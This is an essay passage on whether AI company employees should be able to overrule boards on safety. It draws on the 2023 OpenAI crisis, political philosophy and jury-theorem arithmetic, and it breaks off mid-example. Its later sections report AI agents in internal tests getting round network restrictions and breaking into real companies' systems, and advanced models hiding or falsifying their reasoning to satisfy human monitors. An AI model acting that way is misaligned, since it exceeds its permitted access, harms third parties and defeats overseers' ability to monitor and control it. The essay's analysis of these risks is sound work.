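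Microsoft influenced the choice of directors without having a formal vote. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Microsoft also did not get its way on everything, since Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky". Still, Microsoft had far more say in choosing the new directors than most of the 747 employees whose threat had made the change possible.

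The employees' threat was probably still necessary. Investors had been pressing for Altman's return since Saturday, yet on Sunday the board rejected him again and appointed Shear. If the staff had been willing to work for Shear, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and perhaps a few researchers, and the board would have kept a functioning company. Investors could have made it hard for OpenAI to raise money, which would have hurt because it was losing money, but the damage would have come more slowly than from losing almost all its staff.

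It is unclear whether the staff could have won without Microsoft. Rivals wanted to hire them, and on Monday Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Hassabis and Musk. But those rivals would have hired them gradually, and the board might have held out longer. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not sustain that decision against employees and a wealthy investor acting together.

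The lawsuit did not settle who was responsible. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them, including the one against Microsoft, according to Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026). The claims were about OpenAI's move towards profit, and the events of November 2023 were only part of the evidence.

### Whether safety was at issue

Toner said a few weeks later that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. WilmerHale likewise found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused it. People often remember the crisis as a fight between a cautious board and a staff who wanted to move faster, but the directors did not describe it that way.

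Some of the specific complaints did concern safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what OpenAI's senior lawyer thought about safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever later conceded that he knew of this only second-hand. During the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

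These complaints suggest that the directors cared about honesty partly because they could not supervise a potentially dangerous technology if the chief executive misled them. The dismissal was related to safety in that sense, but the board had not identified a dangerous model or ordered anyone to stop work, so employees had no safety decision to overrule.

The employees who signed the letter also had little reason to think they were overruling a safety decision. At a staff meeting, Sutskever said that the dismissal was needed to make sure OpenAI built AGI that "benefits all of humanity", and some employees took this as a sign that the board thought development was moving too fast. On Saturday, however, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Shear wrote on Sunday night, before the letter appeared on Monday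 morning, that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". If the board had ordered a halt and explained the danger, some of the signatories might have supported it, even with their shares at risk and jobs waiting at Microsoft.

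## Does a right to quit give a right to decide?

The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 could have defended themselves with a short argument:

1. Each employee may quit.
2. Each may say in advance what would make them quit.
3. People may do together what each of them may do alone.
4. So a workforce may set conditions on the company's decisions.

The argument is appealing because it relies on no special privileges. It starts from anyone's freedom to leave a job they dislike and seems to end with a veto over the people who run the company. *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* bases the right to strike on freedom from forced labour, freedom of expression and freedom of association, which correspond closely to the argument's premises. It rejects attempts to derive the right from any one of them alone.

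The freedom to quit needs little defense. An engineer who resigns owes the company at most some notice and an orderly handover. Someone in charge of monitoring a model in public use shouldn't walk out during an emergency, but may leave once it is over.

The freedom covers only a person's own labour, though. According to *Don't Be Evil* (Changfong-Hagen, 2021), the software company Chef announced in 2019 that it would not renew its contracts with two US immigration agencies, after an employee deleted open-source projects in protest. A right to quit cannot justify deleting code that other people rely on, however good the cause.

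### Threatening to leave

If people may do something, they may ordinarily threaten to do it. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) calls this bargaining. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) gives the example of an employee who threatens to take another job unless he gets a promotion. Warning managers before resigning also gives them a chance to reconsider.

Calling a threat to quit coercive doesn't settle whether it is wrong. On Robert Nozick's influential account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person coerces another by credibly threatening to make an option worse, so that the other gives up that option partly to avoid the consequence. OpenAI's staff did roughly this to the directors, but so does anyone who uses a competitor's job offer to get a pay rise.

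Blackmail shows that a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act is not. White's explanation is that a wrongful threat forces the victim to take on a responsibility that belongs to the threatener. A mugger makes the victim responsible for preventing the mugger from shooting. A blackmailer who knows of an affair might be justified in telling the betrayed spouse, but that is a serious decision, and he lets it depend on whether someone pays him. White finds it less objectionable to threaten exposure unless the unfaithful partner confesses, because the threatener may still be acting on a judgement about what the spouse should know.

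The same distinction applies inside an AI company. Suppose a researcher believes a project is dangerous. If she says she will resign unless the company fixes the problem, she is acting on her judgement about the danger. If she offers to stay in return for more shares, she is letting her participation in something she believes is wrong depend on how much the company offers her.

White also objects to threats of self-harm, such as a writer's threat to burn his only manuscript unless someone agrees to go on a date with him. Some of OpenAI's staff came close to making such a threat if, as they later said, they expected to lose money by moving to Microsoft. They left the directors responsible for saving them from a loss they would have inflicted on themselves. Staff who sincerely preferred leaving to working under that board made no such threat.

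Berman adds that the morality of a threat depends partly on what the person making it demands. One engineer may threaten to resign unless the company publishes a failed safety test, while another may threaten to resign unless the company hides it. Both are free to resign, but the second is asking the company to do wrong. The freedom to state conditions is therefore limited, even for a single employee.

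### From one resignation to many

The premise that people may do together whatever each may do alone is much harder to defend. Two petrol stations may each raise their prices, but in most countries they break the law if they agree to do so. People who act together can gain a power that none of them had alone, and that power needs its own justification.

Writing about government in the 17th century, John Locke argued that people are worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of "a hundred thousand single men". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage. Similarly, if 700 OpenAI employees had each decided separately whether to stay, the board would have faced a difficult problem, but by signing one letter with one set of demands, they left it almost no choice. Jakub Pachocki and the few researchers who resigned on the first night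 had simply exercised their freedom to quit, without setting conditions.

Fink and Schubert make a similar point about boycotts in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. If enough consumers join one, they can become a buyers' cartel, which may harm suppliers and reduce what the market produces. But the harm depends on the supplier, because when a cartel deals with a monopoly, neither side can exploit its power in the usual way. The traditional defence of trade unions is similar, since a worker bargaining alone with a large employer is usually the weaker party.

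The political theorist Alex Gourevitch develops a stronger version of that defence. Strikers, unlike people who resign, stop working but still claim their jobs, which can look like a demand for special treatment. In *Quitting Work but Not the Job* (2016), he answers that most people can leave a particular employer but still have to work for another, and at work they must submit to managers' arbitrary authority. In *The Right to Strike* (2018), he treats striking as a right to resist this oppression and thinks it can justify even some lawbreaking.

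This defence fits AI researchers badly. Many could find an equally good job within weeks, and some could probably stop working altogether. Gourevitch observes that skilled workers who are hard to replace can win by staying at home, as nearly 40,000 technicians at Verizon, an American telephone company, did after seven weeks. He thinks warehouse and fast-food workers have the strongest claim but the least chance of winning without occupations or mass pickets. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had enormous leverage and little oppression to resist.

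Less radical defences still apply to them. In *Liberalism and the Right to Strike*, McLeod and Tanyi regard a strike as a form of moral protest, which well-paid people have as much right to make as poor people. They argue that most strikes inconvenience outsiders rather than harm them, but they exclude strikes that threaten "life or limb". That exclusion could matter a great deal at an AI company if staff use their combined power to restart work on a system that could kill people, or to abandon the safeguards on one already in use.

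### Hussain's conditions

The philosopher Waheed Hussain worked out what people who use private economic power for public ends owe to everyone else. His 2012 article, *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?*, is about shoppers, but his reasoning extends naturally to employees. A consumer who boycotts a company to change its behaviour is trying to shape society without going through a legislature. Hussain thought this permissible only under six conditions, which Fink and Schubert quote:

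- The pressure deprives nobody of basic liberties.
- It aims at a reasonable conception of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
- The people applying the pressure decide how to use it in a representative and deliberative way.
- They produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of a law.
- They try to raise public awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

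Google's employees did fairly well by these standards in 2018. In their letter about Project Maven, they appealed to the common good and proposed a general policy on weapons that a legislature could have debated. They did worse on representation, since only about one in twenty signed. It is also debatable whether the democratic process had already addressed the issue, because an elected government had decided to run the programme but not that Google must take part.

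The OpenAI letter did worse. It took away nobody's basic liberties, and the signatories could say they were defending the company's mission. But they organised it over a weekend, and some staff signed under pressure. Although nearly all the staff signed, they represented nobody outside the company. They also asked for particular people to have particular jobs, a demand that could hardly become the basis of a law.

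Hussain exempted people who only want to avoid complicity. A shopper needs no democratic mandate to refuse a product because she doesn't want to be part of how the company makes it, and by the same reasoning an engineer needs none to decline to work on a weapon. Hussain also exempted ordinary shopping for quality and price, because market exchange makes a great many people better off.

Fink and Schubert find this second exemption incoherent, because ordinary shopping also transforms society and a consumer could escape all six conditions by becoming more selfish. Their objection is stronger for AI companies. On Hussain's view, an employee who signed the 2023 letter to prevent a catastrophe would have to satisfy the six conditions, while a colleague who signed only to save the share sale might not. It makes more sense to apply the conditions according to the foreseeable effect of the pressure,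 whatever the motive.

Fink and Schubert also argue that the state has the primary duty to protect people from the effects of social change, so private individuals acquire such duties only when the state fails. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, go further and defend "market vigilantism". Even if Hussain's list is too strict, though, it shows that a large majority of signatures is not enough, because a nearly unanimous workforce may still have considered only its own interests.

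### Permission without authority

Even if a workforce meets all of these conditions, the board has no duty to do what the staff ask. A tenant may threaten to move out unless the landlord repaints the building, and the landlord wrongs nobody by letting the tenant go. But when someone has authority over a decision, others ought to go along with it even if they disagree. The phrase "may set conditions" in the four-step argument blurs this difference. At most, the argument shows that staff may state their conditions and leave if the company refuses.

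American labour law makes a similar distinction. Silbermann explains in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part One* that, under several Supreme Court rulings, employers need not bargain over business decisions that do not affect the material conditions of employment. Employees have a legal right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", but Silbermann thinks this right almost certainly does not cover walkouts over a company's effects on the wider public. Changfong-Hagen wants a broader reading of the right, but warns that the federal labour board tends to favour employers under Republican presidents and employees under Democratic ones.

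Staff who press for a change may therefore lose their jobs. Google dismissed five activist employees within three weeks in late 2019, although it accused four of them of breaking data-security rules. The law lets a company ignore its staff and gives activists uncertain protection, but it cannot stop hundreds of employees from quitting.

Directors must still take a threat to leave seriously because of the damage it could do. If nearly everyone will go, they have to consider the effects on the company and the public, and giving way may be the best thing they can do. But giving way for that reason does not mean accepting that the staff were entitled to decide. If staff threaten to leave unless the company ends a halt that the directors believe is protecting the public, the directors may have a duty to refuse.

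### Self-government at work

Staff need a different argument to show that they should have authority. The political scientist Robert Dahl made one in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing firms, since both make binding decisions for their members. He answered the objection that workers can leave by saying that residents are also free to leave a town, and we don't deny them a vote for that reason.

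In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes many American workplaces as governments unaccountable to the people they rule. She wants workers to have some voice in them, as well as legal rights and the freedom to leave. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes that firms have two chambers, one representing those who invest capital and the other those who invest their labour. Important decisions would need a majority in both.

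In *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Two*, Silbermann extends this reasoning to moral questions about a company's business. When an employer takes on politically contentious work, it changes how employees see themselves and their contribution to society, so on this view they should share in the decision. They might also claim a stake in the company because its reputation affects their pay and their standing with family and friends.

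Defenders of owners' authority reply that the business belongs to its owners, who risked their money on it, and that nobody governs employees in the relevant sense, because employees can go elsewhere. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since either side can end the relationship. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, raised a practical objection in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996): workers with different jobs and prospects want different things from a firm, which makes collective decisions difficult, while investors mostly agree on wanting a return.

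A separate defence of directors' authority draws on a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in *The Limits of Organization* (1974): if one body reviews every decision of another, authority has moved to the reviewer. Employees who can overrule any decision they dislike are therefore more like additional directors, whom nobody appointed, than a check on the existing ones.

None of these replies is decisive. Owners have property in the computers and model weights but not in the staff, so ownership gives them no claim to anyone's labour. OpenAI's board could not have relied on ownership in 2023 anyway, because it answered to a charter and not to investors. And if employment is only an exchange between equals, as the comparison with a grocer implies, staff are as free to withdraw as any customer.

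However, the case for workplace democracy is strongest where employees cannot easily leave, while an employee veto is strongest where they can. This makes the case weaker at AI companies. A researcher with three job offers has great power over her employer, but those offers also reduce her employer's power over her. Dahl's comparison with a town shows that she may still deserve a vote, but she is far from the kind of subject Anderson has most in mind.

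Workplace democracy would not justify what happened at OpenAI either. Dahl wanted members to vote as equals, which would give a recruiter the same say as a leading scientist. Under Ferreras's system, even a unanimous workforce could not reinstate a chief executive unless a majority of investors agreed. Neither Dahl nor Ferreras would treat a public letter as a substitute for a vote.

More fundamentally, all these arguments concern decisions that a firm makes for its own members. They give employees a good claim to share in decisions about working hours, dismissals and rules on what employees may say, but they are much weaker grounds for letting employees decide how much danger to impose on everyone else.

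### People outside the company

Under the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence decisions that affect them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) attribute much of its appeal to this simplicity. Employees can invoke the principle because a halt or a release affects their careers and savings. But so can everyone else the decision affects, and when an AI system could harm the public, most of those people don't work at the company.

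Goodin argues in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until we know which options are available, and choosing the options is itself a decision. To apply the all-affected principle safely, we would have to include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which could mean giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of determining who belongs to a group of voters.

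Staff might answer that they have more at stake than other people. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a proposal to weight each person's vote by how much a decision affects them. Suppose that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees each had a thousand times as much at stake in a release as an ordinary American. Together they would count as 4 million people, against about 340 million for the rest of the country, and would have a little over 1% of the vote. If the danger is death, their stake is not a thousand times anyone else's, and they have even less claim to decide for others.

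*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the principle's supporters fail to specify what is wrong with being affected by a decision one had no part in. A company that launches a better product hurts its competitors, but it does not wrong them or owe them a vote. Exposing people to a risk of death without their consent is more clearly wrong, and employees could do it too, not only directors.

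There is also little reason to expect staff to share their power. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 did not then help the working class gain it, since each new voter would have diluted their own influence. OpenAI's staff likewise asked for new directors but not for a way for the public to take part.

### Complicity

Employees have a concern that most of the public does not, because their own work may contribute to the harm. Silbermann reports in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Three* that a Google worker called it "gut-wrenching" to learn that the company had sold a US immigration agency software she had written. She could reasonably want no part in what the agency did with it.

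The wish to avoid taking part in a wrong supports a right to refuse. In early 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts. They didn't need a theory of how companies should be governed to justify withholding their own labour. But an engineer who stops taking part has already fulfilled that wish. If the company then finds other people to do the work, she may have strong reasons to oppose it, but they are the same reasons any citizen has.

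Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has argued that employees who object to a company's work are free to leave. Silbermann replies that changing jobs is hard and that the next employer may be doing the same thing. The first point is weak for sought-after AI researchers, but the second is much stronger because most of the large AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Still, Silbermann's reply mainly supports letting people refuse particular work without losing their jobs. Silbermann also acknowledges that moral agency may be the justification least suited to collective power, because it depends on each person's own convictions, which a majority can override as easily as a manager can.

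People can refuse work only if they know what it is. When news leaked in August 2018 that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, about 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Because staff can be complicit in what they help build, they have a good claim to be told what their work is for, as well as to refuse it.

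### The same letter twice

Imagine that the board of an AI company plans to release a model that its staff consider dangerous. Ninety per cent of the staff sign a letter saying they will leave for a competitor unless the board cancels the release, and the board cancels it. A year later, the board halts training because it fears the next model is unsafe. The same employees send another letter, threatening to leave for a competitor unless training resumes, and the board gives way again.

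The procedure was the same in both cases. The same people signed under the same pressures, the competitor offered the same jobs, and the public had no say. So if 90% of the staff had a right to decide in the first case, they also had it in the second, and if the board's authority should have protected the halt, it should also have protected the release. Anyone who approves of only the first letter on these facts alone is judging the outcome rather than the procedure.

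A good result doesn't make a procedure legitimate, though preventing a disaster may be worth a bad procedure. Hussain's example is a rich person who bribes officials to spend more on healthcare for the poor. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether people who approve of boycotts for animal welfare must also accept boycotts of pharmacies that stock the morning-after pill. A defender of employee power has to answer the same kind of question about the second letter. Claiming that staff understand the technology better than directors doesn't answer it, because the staff would have the same expertise in both cases.

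A more promising reply is that staff may refuse to do something but may not force a company to let them do it. This has some support, because an engineer who helps release a dangerous model contributes to the harm, while one who obeys a halt usually only stops working on the model. A company can also resume training after an unnecessary halt but may be unable to undo a mistaken release. Someone could adopt a general rule for these reasons before knowing which side would be right in a particular dispute, and so approve of only the first letter without simply choosing the result they prefer.

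But this argument supports only a stop-only right, which would not have let OpenAI's staff choose their chief executive. The limit would also apply when employees were correct. If the directors ordered a halt because they had misread a test, and 90% of the staff could prove it, the staff could show them the evidence and argue, and any of them could resign, but they could not threaten to resign together to force the company to start again.

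## Do employees judge safety better than boards?

The usual argument for letting employees overrule a board on safety is that they know more than the directors. Employees run the tests, read the records of what a model did, and know which checks a team skipped to meet a deadline. Directors get most of their information from the executives they supervise, so they may not learn of a failed test until the next meeting, if at all. Toner says ChatGPT's release took OpenAI's board by surprise, which suggests that a board could easily miss a failed test.

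Employees clearly see more than boards do, but they don't always understand what they see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The directors presumably knew even less in May, but a board can order an audit, and in this case the audit mattered more than being close to the work.

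### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

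Some of this was inside knowledge. Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Hubinger, who is as well placed to know as almost anyone, said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

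Hubinger's 10 per cent, on the other hand, is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years. Still, researchers could evidently reach a figure that high without seeing any of Anthropic's recent models.

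Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that warnings like Marks's are too vague to count as risk assessments. Benthall defines risk as the probability of a harmful event (hazard) × the value of what it threatens (exposure) × how badly the event would damage it (vulnerability). Benthall objects that "AI" does not specify a hazard and that it is unclear what Marks thinks is as bad as extinction. These objections are fair, but Marks was mainly describing what developers believe, and outsiders can learn from that even if the belief is imprecise.

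Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers. His main criticism was therefore a forecast about competition. He made it after four months at Anthropic, but a director or an economist could have made it too.

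The episode is also weak evidence that staff knew something their leaders did not. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon also doubted the judgement of OpenAI's staff, who he wrote had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he was right, a vote of OpenAI's workforce could have gone badly wrong on the question he cared about most.

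### The unreleased models

Employees were more critical of their leaders two months later. *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

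The report's best evidence concerns how the models behaved. According to Mills's sources, the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. But the report does not identify which models had these problems or describe the tests in enough detail for anyone to check the claims.

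The insiders disagreed about whether the companies should release such models or train more of them, which is a matter of judgement. Some thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. It is hard to tell how common either view was, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of the staff.

The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more. Marks may have meant senior researchers, or executives may worry about AI in general without following the latest tests. In reply to the report, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its reply that the danger was serious.

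Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but described ignoring people who could see unreleased models as reckless. Both points also apply to the November report. Testimony from two dozen insiders is a very good reason for a board to investigate, but it does not establish that the insiders are right.

### The jury theorem

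Even if no single employee is a reliable judge, a large workforce might be. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785, in a result now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. If the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

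Suppose each person is right 55 per cent of the time. A majority of three such people is right about 57 per cent of the time. Among 700 people, roughly the size of OpenAI's workforce in 2023, an average of 385 will be right. That number typically varies by only about 13, so it very rarely falls to 350 or below, and the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

People's judgments are independent when one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely, and independent people can still agree. If 700 people each examine separate evidence and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is very strong evidence, but if they all read the same misleading report, their agreement is little better evidence than the report alone.

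Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when people's errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone is right or wrong together. A common approximation for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 700 people and a correlation of 0.3, there are 700 divided by 210.7, or about 3.3, effective votes, and the majority is right only about 57 per cent of the time. Hiring more people hardly helps, because at that correlation a workforce of any size has at most 3.33 effective votes. Even at a correlation of 0.01, 700 people have only about 88 effective votes, and their majority is right about 83 per cent of the time.

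The 57 per cent is a rough approximation, because the result depends on the pattern of correlation between people's errors as well as its strength. If everyone copies the same person on 30 per cent of questions and judges alone on the rest, the correlation is again 0.3, but the majority is right about 86 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent and the 0.3 are also illustrative, not measurements from any AI company. But the calculation shows that a letter with 700 signatures could be nearly conclusive evidence or almost no evidence, depending on how the signatories formed their views.

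### Why colleagues make the same mistakes

People at the same company tend to rely on the same information, so if a safety test misses a danger, everyone who trusts the test is likely to miss it too. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic first said the models seemed to believe those systems were simulated. It later withdrew that conclusion as too strong, Gonzales reports. Any employee who had accepted the first explanation would have shared the mistake, however carefully they reasoned from it.

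Models that disguise their reasoning make this problem worse, since one convincing false explanation can fool everyone who reads it. Each person's chance of being right might then fall below one half, in which case the jury theorem implies that adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 700 people judge independently but are each right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

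An open letter adds another source of shared error because people can see who has already signed. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that once enough people have endorsed a belief, others may reasonably set aside their own judgement and copy them, which economists call an information cascade. For example, an engineer who doubts a letter's claim might see that 500 colleagues have signed, assume they know something she doesn't, and sign too. The next person sees 501 names, although the last one added no information. Some of OpenAI's staff also felt pressure to sign in 2023, which would have added names even from people who kept their doubts.

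Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for a similar message that Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024. The difference in views is not evidence of which of them was better informed.

But sudden agreement can also reveal what people already thought. According to paddo, Mowshowitz described the response to Coxon as a preference cascade, in which people voice a private belief once others have done so. Hubinger and Marks probably fit this description better than the engineer in the example, since both work on safety and gave their own reasons. If they reached their views separately, each adds evidence to Coxon's testimony, though they may still have learned from the same tests and from one another.

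It often makes sense for an individual to defer to leaders, because a chief scientist usually knows more than a new recruit. But if everyone follows the chief scientist, 700 votes reflect only one person's judgement. Leaders can also pass on assumptions that few people examine. Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that no other company would act responsibly and that Anthropic therefore had to get there first. He told Mills in September that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If this view of rivals is wrong, it would make staff too willing to accept danger.

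AI company employees are also a self-selected group among people who understand AI. Those who think the work is indefensible mostly don't apply, and some who come to think so leave, as Coxon did. The remaining employees may therefore be more comfortable with the technology than experts as a whole.

Selection can also work the other way, since people who already fear AI may choose to join AI companies. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was alarmed about AI before he joined either company. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship in political technology and a reported scholarship from funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. The article is hostile and relies partly on records that Goertzel could not confirm. Even if it is right, a person can be worried before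 taking a job and then see good evidence for the worry. But if 50 employees joined because they already feared extinction, their shared concern should not be counted as 50 independent discoveries of the danger.

Anthropic's staff may be becoming less uniform. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reported in August that Amodei worried about people joining for the wrong reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes "true believers" and effective altruists from "IPO hopefuls". More variety could make employees' errors less correlated, but it would improve their collective judgement only if the newcomers were also reasonably accurate, and money may bias them in a different direction.

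### Small boards and small teams

The same arithmetic gives some support to boards. If seven directors judged independently and each were right 55 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of the 700 correlated employees. But directors' errors are correlated too. OpenAI's directors in 2023 relied heavily on evidence from Murati, and if a board gets all its information from one executive, it has roughly one source regardless of its size.

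Expertise matters more than the number of employees who agree, and it varies widely among staff. Hubinger and Marks study whether models behave safely, while Coxon worked on making them more capable. A recruiter or a salesperson may know no more about a failed test than a board director does, yet their signatures on an open letter count as much as a safety researcher's.

Suppose 20 safety researchers have studied a model and are each right 80 per cent of the time, while the company's other 680 employees are guessing. If everyone judges independently, a majority of the 20 will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A majority of all 700 will be right only about two-thirds of the time, because chance variation in the guesses can outweigh the researchers' votes. Safety researchers use many of the same methods, so their errors probably overlap. But even with a correlation of 0.3, the approximation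 gives a majority of the 20 about a 90 per cent chance of being right.

These figures suggest that it is better to ask the people who ran the tests than to poll the whole workforce. But safety staff can also be wrong. People who chose a career in preventing AI disasters may overestimate danger, while people whose job is to improve a model may underestimate it. A board needs to hear evidence from both groups and know which of them ran the tests.

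### Restoring some independence

Defenders of employee judgement can rightly answer that discussion makes people better informed as well as more alike, and the gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence. If talking to colleagues raised everyone's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent, then by the same approximation a majority vote of 700 would be right about 79 per cent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.3. This works only if the discussion spreads evidence, because spreading confidence or fear makes people more alike without making them more accurate.

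A company could also ask staff for their views by secret ballot, before anyone sees a running total. This would make it harder to copy colleagues or punish dissenters, so the result would better reflect what people believe. The ballot would be more useful if it also asked what evidence each person had seen, since a director could then separate 20 first-hand reports from 680 guesses. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for individual objections. They would give an outside supervisor the names of those who challenge a decision but keep the names out of the public summary, so that junior staff could object without fear of retaliation.

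Secret ballots cannot help when everyone relies on the same faulty test. In that case, a company needs separate evidence. For example, two teams could test a model with different methods, without seeing each other's results until both have finished. If both find the same danger, their agreement is far stronger evidence than a second team's approval of the first team's report.

Outside evaluators can provide some of this evidence, and preparing for them can expose what a company has missed. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR. According to Gonzales, Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, which its staff had been able to access all along, and found nothing else as serious.

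However, evaluators may not be independent. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) criticises the close social ties among AI safety workers, many of whom share a long-standing internet subculture. The summary printed with the essay's Chinese translation, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), places evaluators and the people they evaluate in one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. It calls for compulsory disclosure of interests and for others to reproduce the results. The essay is an opinion piece, and friends can criticise each other's work honestly. But if evaluators share training, friends and assumptions with a company's staff, their agreement with the staff is weaker evidence than their separate employer suggests.

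### How much risk the public should bear

Better procedures can help staff answer technical questions, such as how often a model tries to escape a test environment and whether the safeguards would catch it. These questions have right and wrong answers, and safety researchers will often answer them more accurately than directors.

How much danger the public should accept in return for AI's benefits is a different kind of question. The people in the September dispute largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to respond. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Marks stayed at Anthropic, hoping that safety research would make extinction less likely. Amodei proposed slowing development without halting training. More test results might have narrowed their differences, but they would not have shown what chance of disaster is worth taking.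 The three also had to guess how competitors and governments would behave, and experts on language models have no special insight into that.

The jury theorem is of little help here because it applies only when one answer is correct and voters are more likely than not to find it. If 700 employees unanimously accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, they have shown how much risk they are willing to take, but other people may want to take less. Coxon argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI, and the same objection applies when a company's staff decide instead of its board.

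## How shares and loyalty shape what employees want

Employees who own shares have a financial stake in how much risk the public runs. A halt could immediately cut the value of their shares, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people who own none.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is training a model that might cause a serious accident. Halting training would rule out the accident but cost the company 20 per cent of its value. An accident would cost the company 60 per cent of its value and cause outsiders harm equal to ten times the company's full value.

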